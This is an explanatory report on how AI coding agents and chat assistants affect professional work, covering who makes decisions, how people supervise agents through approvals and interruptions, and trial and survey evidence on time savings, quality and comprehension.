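# AI coding agents and chat assistants in professional work: speed, quality and human understanding

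## What the tools do and how their effects are measured

AI coding agents and chat assistants are programs that draft code or prose from written instructions. Both run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and code and use those patterns to generate new text and code. A software developer can ask for a new feature and get back a set of edited files, and an analyst can ask for a report and get back several pages of text. A person is normally still responsible for the result.

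These tools produce a first draft far faster than anyone can type one. It is harder to establish how much time they save on the finished work, and how they affect its quality and people's understanding of it.

### Completion, chat and agents

Code completion tools came first. They suggest the rest of a line or a whole function as a developer types, and the developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. Deep TabNine worked this way in 2019. GitHub, where many teams keep their code, previewed its Copilot tool in June 2021 and made it generally available within a year. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and popularized the chat assistant, an AI model that answers in a conversation and leaves the user to copy or adapt its answers. A chat assistant can explain an error message or draft a function, but the developer must still paste the code into the right file, run it and tell the assistant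 what went wrong.

A coding agent is an AI system that, after one instruction, reads files, edits code and runs commands itself over many steps. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) compares this process to a programmer's cycle of editing, running and debugging. The agent searches the code, makes a change, runs it, and works on any error that results. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) distinguish tools mainly by who carries out the work. Completion and chat tools only propose text and leave the work to the developer, whereas an agent does work that the developer specifies and verifies. By their chronology, no widely used tool carried out the work itself before March 2024, and mass-market agents arrived between November 2024 and May 2025.

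Better models made the change practical. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a real reported problem, given the report and the project's code. The best model in late 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems, and in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 solved more than 70% of those in a human-validated version.

The older forms are still in use. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users reported using coding agents and 63% chatbots. Some products also combine the forms. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that Copilot and Cursor, which began as suggestion and chat tools, have both added agent functions. A study's date is therefore only a rough guide to what "AI" meant in it, which was probably completion in 2022 and may well be an agent in 2026.

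Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It reports that by November 2026 the strongest models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they were still weaker on work that calls for judgment. JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). In that survey, 90% reported using agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

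A session is one continuous piece of work with a tool, and a turn is one instruction and everything the tool does in response. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes use of the company's agent Claude Code. It reports that a typical session has about four turns, and that each instruction sets off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

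### A small change, from request to release

Suppose customers of an online shop want to filter their past orders by year. With a coding agent, the change might go through the following steps.

| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A product manager describes the filter in the team's task list | Person |
| Plan | The agent reads the code and proposes an approach; the developer corrects it | Both |
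| Edits | The agent changes four files | AI |
| Tests | The agent runs the existing tests, adds one and repairs a failure | AI |
| Pull request | The agent packages the changes and describes them; the developer looks them over | Both |
| Review | A colleague reads the change, perhaps after an automated reviewer | Person, sometimes AI as well |
| Merge | A team member accepts the change | Person |
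| Release | The team puts the new version in front of customers | Mostly person |

At the planning step, the developer might correct the agent in a single sentence, saying that the year should follow the customer's time zone, not the server's. The agent could not have learned this from the code. The tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected, and they catch only the mistakes that a person or agent thought to test for. If the agent misunderstood the request, its new test may treat the wrong behavior as correct.

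A pull request (PR) is a set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the shared code. Merging a pull request means accepting its changes into that code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, each one has a page that shows the discussion, the results of automated checks and a line-by-line view of what changed. In code review, someone other than the author, or an automated reviewer, checks the pull request.

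When an agent writes code, it is less clear who the author is, and the developer who requested the work might claim to be an independent reviewer. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent start as drafts and need approval from a person other than that developer. Automated workflows on the pull request also wait until a person allows them to run. Other tools and teams set their own rules.

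In a substantive review, a person writes at least one comment on the change. In a silent approval, a person approves it without any written comment. Researchers can count both from project records, but the counts are an imperfect guide to how carefully people read the code. A colleague who reads every line, finds nothing wrong and clicks "approve" leaves the same record as one who approves without reading anything.

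Release is the step where developers report the least use of AI. In Stack Overflow's survey, only 20% of respondents said they use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, compared with 67% who use it to generate code in areas they know. This may be changing. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to operating software, which includes deployment, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The two sets of figures are compatible because the first counts people and the second counts sessions.

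Writing a report with a chat assistant is less structured. A transport analyst, for example, might have to write ten pages on late buses for a manager. The analyst pastes in notes, asks the assistant for an outline, and reorders it. Over the next several turns, the assistant drafts each section and rewrites passages that the analyst finds too long or too confident. The analyst checks the figures against the original data, copies the text into a document, and sends it to the manager, who reads it before publication. The assistant does much of the wording, while the analyst supplies the facts and decides what the report should argue. The finished document may not show which sentences came from the assistant, and no test fails when a sentence is false, so catching errors depends on how closely the analyst and the manager read.

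### Four outcomes

Claims that AI makes people "more productive" can refer to several outcomes, and a gain in one is weak evidence about the others.

*Time on a task* is the most familiar measure. Speedup is the change in the time a task takes with AI compared with the same kind of task without it. The figure depends on whether the researcher counts all the elapsed time or only the time the developer spends working on the task, because a developer can answer email while an agent runs. It also depends on how the change is expressed, since a task that falls from eight hours to four can be described as taking 50% less time or as being done 100% faster.

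*Amount produced* is often measured as throughput, the number of units of work (usually pull requests) completed per person per month. Writing code faster may not raise throughput much, because each change still has to wait for a reviewer. Pass-through is the share of a gain in one step, such as writing code, that shows up in finished output. If a team writes 50% more code but merges only 20% more pull requests of the same size, pass-through is 40%.

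*Quality* in code means whether it works, how often it needs repair and how easily someone can change it later. In prose, it covers accuracy and clarity. *Comprehension* is how well people can recall, explain and predict the behaviour of work they have submitted. A program can run flawlessly even when nobody on the team could explain why, and their lack of understanding may become visible only when something breaks.

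An invented developer, Ines, shows how these outcomes can separate.

| | Month without an agent | Month with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working time per change | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Pull requests merged | 10 | 15 |
| Merged changes that later need repair | 1 | 3 |
| Merged changes Ines can explain unaided | 9 | 9 |

Ines works twice as fast and merges 50% more changes. The share that need repair doubles, from 10% to 20%, and the share she can explain drops from 90% to 60%. But the number that need no repair rises from 9 to 12, so her manager and the colleague who handles customer complaints could judge the same month in opposite ways. A second developer might make the opposite trade, using the agent to write many extra tests, taking seven hours per change and shipping nothing that needs repair.

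One reason to expect quality and comprehension to suffer is automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine's work less closely after it has usually been right. How much this affects people who use these tools has to be measured, and the results depend partly on the kind of study.

### Four kinds of evidence

A randomized trial assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI. This keeps the keenest or most skilled people from clustering in one group, so the tool is the likeliest cause of any sizeable difference in results. The work in such trials is usually less realistic. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. Participants randomly assigned Fable 5, the newer of two Anthropic models, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the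 older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Both groups had AI, so the result measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI. It also comes from one task with a clear score.

Trials are often short as well. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants that used 187 different measures in total. Across all study types, 34 of the papers were one-off studies and only six were long-term. Most of this research would miss a problem that takes half a year to appear, such as code that nobody dares to change.

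Difference-in-differences compares the change among people who adopt a tool with the change among others over the same period. If adopters go from 10 to 16 pull requests a month while others go from 10 to 12, the tool's estimated effect is four extra pull requests a month. Researchers can use this method to study real work over many months. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, but people often adopt a tool because their work is about to change.

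The economists Quispe and Xu studied 5,346 developers on GitHub. Developers started from an average of 0.9 programming languages and worked in 2.5 more than expected from the comparison group in the month they adopted Claude Code. But some may have installed the agent because they had already decided to build something in an unfamiliar language. The effect survived several checks, and about two-thirds of it remained when Quispe and Xu excluded all code co-authored by Claude. The checks cannot establish why developers adopted the agent when they did, so the economists describe their estimates as associations.

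Usage logs record what people did with a tool, on a larger scale than experiments can. Anthropic drew on about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. Logs don't show what happens outside the product, so the company could not see whether anyone kept the code. Instead, it had a model read each transcript and judge whether the session succeeded. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved at least partial success 89% of the time, but only 34% of the time under a stricter standard that required full success and hard evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers on the strict measure, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may be more inclined to confirm that they got what they wanted. The company was also studying its own product, and it left out sessions that ran without a person in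 the conversation.

Self-report, or asking people, is the only practical way to learn how the work feels, but it measures time and other quantities poorly. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers attributed on average 47% of their code to agents alone, 38% to themselves with AI help and 27% to themselves without it. These shares add up to 112%, which the company attributes to its broad answer ranges and possible inaccuracy in the replies. People's memories and expectations also shift. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), citing a survey by the software company Atlassian, reports that the share of developers who said AI saves them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that year, so the drop may reflect developers forgetting how long the work used to take,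 or different people answering.

The wording of survey questions can bias the results. Wittig and colleagues cite survey items that ask people whether they agree that AI improves their productivity. A person who disagrees may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse, and the researcher cannot tell which. In the papers they reviewed, 71% of results based on perception were favourable to AI, compared with 55% of results based on objective measurement. They treat the comparison as exploratory because some papers contributed several results, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if people tend to overestimate their own gains.

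## Who decides and who checks while an agent is working

In the order-history example, the developer made one decision, whose time zone determines the year, and the agent made many smaller ones, such as which files to edit. Anthropic measured how common this division of decisions is in a June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Much of the detailed evidence on how people direct agents comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, so findings from elsewhere are especially useful.

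### Planning and execution

Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. The model also sorted the decisions into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

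These percentages count every decision equally, although one planning decision can matter more than fifty execution decisions. They also depend on how decisions are sorted into planning and execution. Anthropic counted the choice of programming language as execution, although many teams would treat it as part of the design. And when a developer picks one of three approaches offered by an agent, the developer has made the decision, but the agent came up with the options. The 70% figure is better evidence that people choose the direction of the work than that they think of it themselves.

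The amount of work an agent does between instructions depends on who makes the decisions. Some instructions set off more than 100 actions, ten times the average. When people made over 80% of the execution decisions themselves, Claude took about eight actions per instruction. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. It also wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, or 40 minutes for a session of four turns, so most people supervising an agent probably have to choose what to look at.

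OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division among the company's staff. Its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, but people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This is the company's account of who is responsible for what, not a count of decisions. How much an agent can do alone also varies greatly with the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

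At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024. This figure measures who wrote the code, and a person may still direct a change that an AI mostly writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated, "but humans remain involved". At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). "Steer or contribute" is a broad category that may cover both a one-sentence correction and a day of rewriting.

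Some support comes from outside the AI companies. The academic study *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed and surveyed experienced developers, and concluded that they control agents rather than "vibe coding", which means describing what one wants and accepting the agent's code without reading it. Developers may be more careful than usual when a researcher is watching.

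Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions to 19% in Anthropic's data, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. The company's rough estimate of what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27% on average. Better models may have left fewer bugs to fix. New users may also have brought different work, since the fastest-growing groups outside software were in management, sales and law. Either way, more of the work now produces things like sales reports, which people can't check by running tests as a developer can with a new function.

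### How much knowledge of the task helps

Anthropic also had a model rate each person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating measures expertise in the task rather than in the person's job. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can rate as an expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner.

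An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and about 600 words for a novice's. Most of this gap seems to come from differences in the people and their tasks. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 40% more over the whole scale, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

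Expertise was also associated with better results. The strict standard, verified success, requires hard evidence. The comparison below adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month, and whether the person worked in software. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained clear signs of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
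|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Formal training in programming matters less. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, only five percentage points below those in software.

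However, part of the link between expertise and success could come from the scoring, because a model graded both from the same transcripts. A person who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. Claude also has fewer reasons to correct someone whose session is going well, which could make that person look more expert. The scoring is less likely to explain the gap in partial success, since that measure requires no hard evidence, but it still depends on a model's judgment.

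Anthropic compared some of the grades with records that the product collects automatically. Of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or modifying code, more than 90% showed code changes. It is much harder to check whether a person is an expert, and the company acknowledges that many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to settle this. The logs also don't record real-world outcomes, so a verified success may include code that passed its tests and later failed for customers.

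### Approving and interrupting

A person can supervise a running agent by approving each action, or by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's choice between these changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

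Interruptions increased too. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. On this reading, they spend less attention on routine steps and more on important ones. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this interpretation some support.

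The agent's own pauses may also provide some supervision. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, which is a planning decision. An experienced user who expects such questions has less need to watch every step. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that has misunderstood a request may continue without asking.

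The same numbers can also mean that people supervise less. The Decoder wrote of the study that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The share of fully auto-approved sessions rose by more than 20 percentage points, while the share of interrupted turns rose by only four. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. If they interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they stop only about 3% of turns to correct the agent or give it information. Many of their other interruptions would happen because Claude is slow or because they have enough help to continue alone.

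Switching to automatic approval would also cause some increase in interruptions by itself. People who approve each action can stop a bad one by rejecting it, which doesn't count as an interruption. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent partway through a turn. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people caught fewer mistakes in total.

Two other results in the study are consistent with less supervision, though both have another explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so people may have intervened less because there was less to fix. In agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67%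 on highly complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. This difference may arise because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that estimated them sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Turn length complicates both readings. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so on most turns a person can wait for the result and correct any mistakes in the next instruction. Such a correction is supervision, but it doesn't count as an interruption. Stopping the agent partway matters more on long turns. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

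The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked working this way had probably stopped long before reaching that number. The heavy users may also have had harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions regardless of how closely they watched.

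The rise in interruptions makes it unlikely that experienced users simply stop paying attention, but it doesn't show that they pay attention to the right things. The study counted only how often people stepped in, and researchers would also need to know how many serious mistakes each group missed.

More recent data suggest that people pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people approve 97% of prompts about a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and they become less vigilant as sessions get longer. Anthropic published these figures to support a new default that requires fewer approvals, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

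Most single actions are routine, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The decline over long sessions is more worrying because it is the pattern we would expect from automation complacency. The higher rejection rate for plans fits the division of decisions in the session study. Developers have strong views about what they want built, and a plan lets them object before the agent starts work.

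People outside the AI companies also seem to accept most of what AI gives them, though rarely word for word. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, respondents used 66% of AI outputs with minor revisions at most, but only 6% with no changes. They revised 27% more extensively and largely redid another 5%. Light editing can mean that the output was good or that nobody checked it closely, and Epoch AI warns against treating it as a direct measure of quality. The 6% figure suggests that most workers read at least part of what they use.

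### What people hand over and what they keep

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check. The answer bands were also wide, so someone who could delegate nothing would have given the same answer as someone who could delegate one day's work a week. On the survey form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, 0–20% was the lowest choice for a similar question about the following year.

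The interviews help explain the gap between using Claude and delegating to it. Staff handed over tasks when the result was much easier to check than to produce. They also delegated work that was self-contained, repetitive or dull, and code they planned to throw away. On average, they said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. They mostly kept strategy, high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organization. Some skipped the agent for jobs of under ten minutes, or when explaining what they knew about the code would have taken longer than writing the change.

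Some people preferred to use Claude within their own expertise, where they could recognize a wrong answer. Others used it for work they knew little about, because it saved them the most effort there. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior engineer might suggest and only an experienced one would recognize as a problem.

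Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. This included nice-to-have dashboards, extra documentation and tests, and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. Backend engineers built user interfaces, and researchers made their own visualizations. Much of this is useful, and mistakes in a small internal tool may do little harm. But working this way means people increasingly supervise work in fields they don't know well, and in the session study, novices at a task had the worst results.

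The survey is already old by the standards of these tools. The best models available to staff at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and several employees described the boundary of what they would delegate as a moving target. Anthropic's internal logs show it moving even before the survey. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use. The longest run of actions without human input more than doubled, from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. (The figure of around ten actions in the session study is lower because it is an average over all instructions, not the longest run in each session.)

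The sample also has weaknesses. About half of the responses came from people who answered a post on internal message channels. The rest came from the 31% who replied out of 207 employees the researchers contacted directly. People with strong opinions, whether favorable or critical, may have been more likely to answer. The answers weren't anonymous, and staff were assessing their own employer's product, which makes their praise less credible but their worries more so.

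One of these worries was that developers who use agents might lose the skills they need to supervise them. To supervise an agent well, a developer must be able to read code critically and notice when a design will cause trouble. Developers build and maintain that ability largely by writing and debugging code, which is the work they now hand to the agent. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One employee explained that someone who tracks down a hard bug alone reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug, but learns how the whole system works in the process. An agent that goes straight to the bug saves that time, but the person doesn't gain that knowledge.

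Other employees were less concerned. Some thought they were learning faster because they could try more ideas, and one was sure that lost skills would come back if needed. Another compared the change to the arrival of high-level programming languages, which freed most engineers from managing a computer's memory by hand. Most engineers no longer understand memory in depth, and the profession has managed well enough. But the comparison is limited, because staff were still checking most of what Claude produced, while the software that translates a high-level language follows fixed rules and is very rarely wrong, so hardly anyone needs to check its output.

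The interviews record what people feared and hoped, but only comprehension tests can establish whether they understand less of their own work. The effect may differ by age and experience. One senior engineer mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned to recognize by programming "the hard way". They said that earlier in their career they would have had to make a deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

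## How much time the tools save on a task

The first controlled trials, run before agents were in common use, mostly found large time savings. In a trial by Peng and colleagues (2023), developers hired through the freelance site Upwork wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took about 56% less time, and less experienced developers benefited most. The estimate of the time saved was imprecise. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, as 21% to 89%.

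A task like this suits AI unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that participants could see the automated tests their code had to pass, and that the model had probably learned from many similar programs.

Cui and colleagues (2025) instead ran three field experiments with developers doing their ordinary jobs. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, measured in pull requests. If they worked the same hours and their tasks stayed the same size, each task took about 21% less time. But developers with AI may split the same work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count without saving time. Paradis and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by setting the tasks themselves in a trial inside a company, and also found a saving of 21%.

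### Real tasks in familiar projects

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial that combined real work with tasks fixed in advance. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

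Each developer first listed real bugs and features to work on, breaking up anything likely to take more than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens, submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported how long they had worked before the review and after it.

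On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and in most of these tasks they used its chat or agent functions. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI.

METR calculated the effect as follows:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

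Becker and colleagues estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the data are compatible with a very small slowdown or a severe one. The unadjusted averages show a 34% increase in time, but the estimate accounts for the tasks randomly assigned to AI being slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to save time, as had the 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts whom METR asked for predictions. The table shows their answers converted into minutes for a task that takes one hour without AI.

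| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

After weeks of using the tools, the developers believed that AI had saved them 12 minutes on such a task, when on average it had added 11 minutes. They had a fair idea of which tasks would be long: the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6 both with AI and without it. The effect of AI is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both ways.

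### Why AI cost these developers time

METR labeled the activity in some of the screen recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output (about 4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up that output (about 9%). The share of time with no visible activity on screen also rose somewhat.

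Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to stop using it at any point, which should have limited the time they lost, but they didn't notice that it was slowing them down. Another was unreliable output. In Cursor, they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand.

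The other three causes relate to the projects and how well the developers knew them. The projects were large and complex, which made the AI more likely to make mistakes. The developers also knew them extremely well, and much of what they knew wasn't written down where the AI could read it. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code a change belongs.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar. On unfamiliar ones, they sometimes reported large time savings. A developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when code changes) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. These comparisons split a small sample into smaller groups, and METR calls this part of its analysis speculative.

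This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that people with more expertise in a task succeed with Claude Code more often. An expert can get better work out of an agent than a novice does and still save less time, because the expert would have been fast alone.

METR found evidence against several other explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used a similar editor in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor is unlikely to be the cause. Most used models that were among the best available at the time. Other explanations remain open. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, perhaps because they did more than the task required. But this difference wasn't statistically significant, and those who said they had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the rest. Some developers also said AI made the work less tiring, so they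 may have knowingly given up some speed for ease.

One participant's account helps explain how slower work can feel faster. This developer was the only active maintainer of a project with about a million lines of code, and did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI allowed. The agent kept failing to follow the project's conventions, even with plenty of examples in neighboring files. After the developer rewrote the instructions several times, it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some odd way and need a fresh session. Getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, which was more fun than writing near-identical tests by hand, but the developer doubted that it was quicker. On the tasks without AI, the developer simply wrote code they knew well.

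One task this developer did with AI took over four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes. That proves little by itself, because the developer's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, both with and without AI. Some tasks done with AI may also have been harder than they looked, and such differences average out only over many tasks.

The trial's main limit is its setting. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large savings in small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to help even developers like those in the trial. Mass-market agents were just arriving at the time, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The gap between how fast developers feel they work and how fast they actually work may last longer, because better models don't make it easier to know how long a task would have taken without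 them.

### A second experiment and its missing tasks

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). A task that takes an hour without AI would therefore take returning developers about 49 minutes and new ones about 58. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

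Only 10 of the original 16 developers chose to return, so the change from a 19% increase in the first trial to an 18% reduction does not by itself show that the tools had improved enormously. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because of who had stopped taking part.

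Participants in METR's study had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of the developers it tried to recruit didn't want to. Those who expect AI to help them most are the most likely to refuse. If they are even partly right, the average time saved is lower among the remaining developers than among all developers. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

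Those who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a potential time saving of 90%.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves three minutes on each of six tasks and 45 minutes on each of the other four, so all ten take 402 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 33%. If the developer keeps those four out of a study because they would hate to do them by hand, the researchers measure a saving of only 5% on the other six.

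Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the completed ones would understate how long work takes without AI, which would again make AI seem less useful than it is.

Running several agents at once also makes it unclear how long a task took. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and does unrelated work during the 50 minutes the agent needs. AI seems to have saved no time if the developer reports 60 minutes, and 83% if they report ten. The first figure leaves out the other work they did, and the second leaves out any time lost switching between tasks. METR considers the reported times unreliable for people who work this way.

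METR thinks that the missing developers and tasks probably make its estimates a lower bound on the true savings. They seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, but they probably include the heaviest users of AI. An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 6% saving over the whole published sample. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD estimated that the saving would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that gained most.

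TFD presents that figure as an exercise, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. It could be too high, since TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored large savings, or too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

METR thought, based largely on conversations with participants, that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It described its data as only very weak evidence of how much more. The evidence suggests that agents were saving experienced developers some time by then, but it doesn't support a precise figure.

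### Why speed exceeds value

People's own estimates are far higher. METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (May 2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become. One question asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

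Ines, the invented developer from the first section, is an example of how AI can increase the speed of work more than its value. Without AI, she fixes four bugs in an eight-hour day, at two hours each. With AI, each fix takes an hour and a half. She uses the remaining two hours to build a dashboard that would have taken her 18 hours by hand. Her team values the dashboard about as much as one and a half bug fixes.

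| | Time by hand | Time with AI | Value, in bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bug fixes | 8 hours | 6 hours | 4 |
| Dashboard | 18 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 |
| Total | 26 hours | 8 hours | 5.5 |

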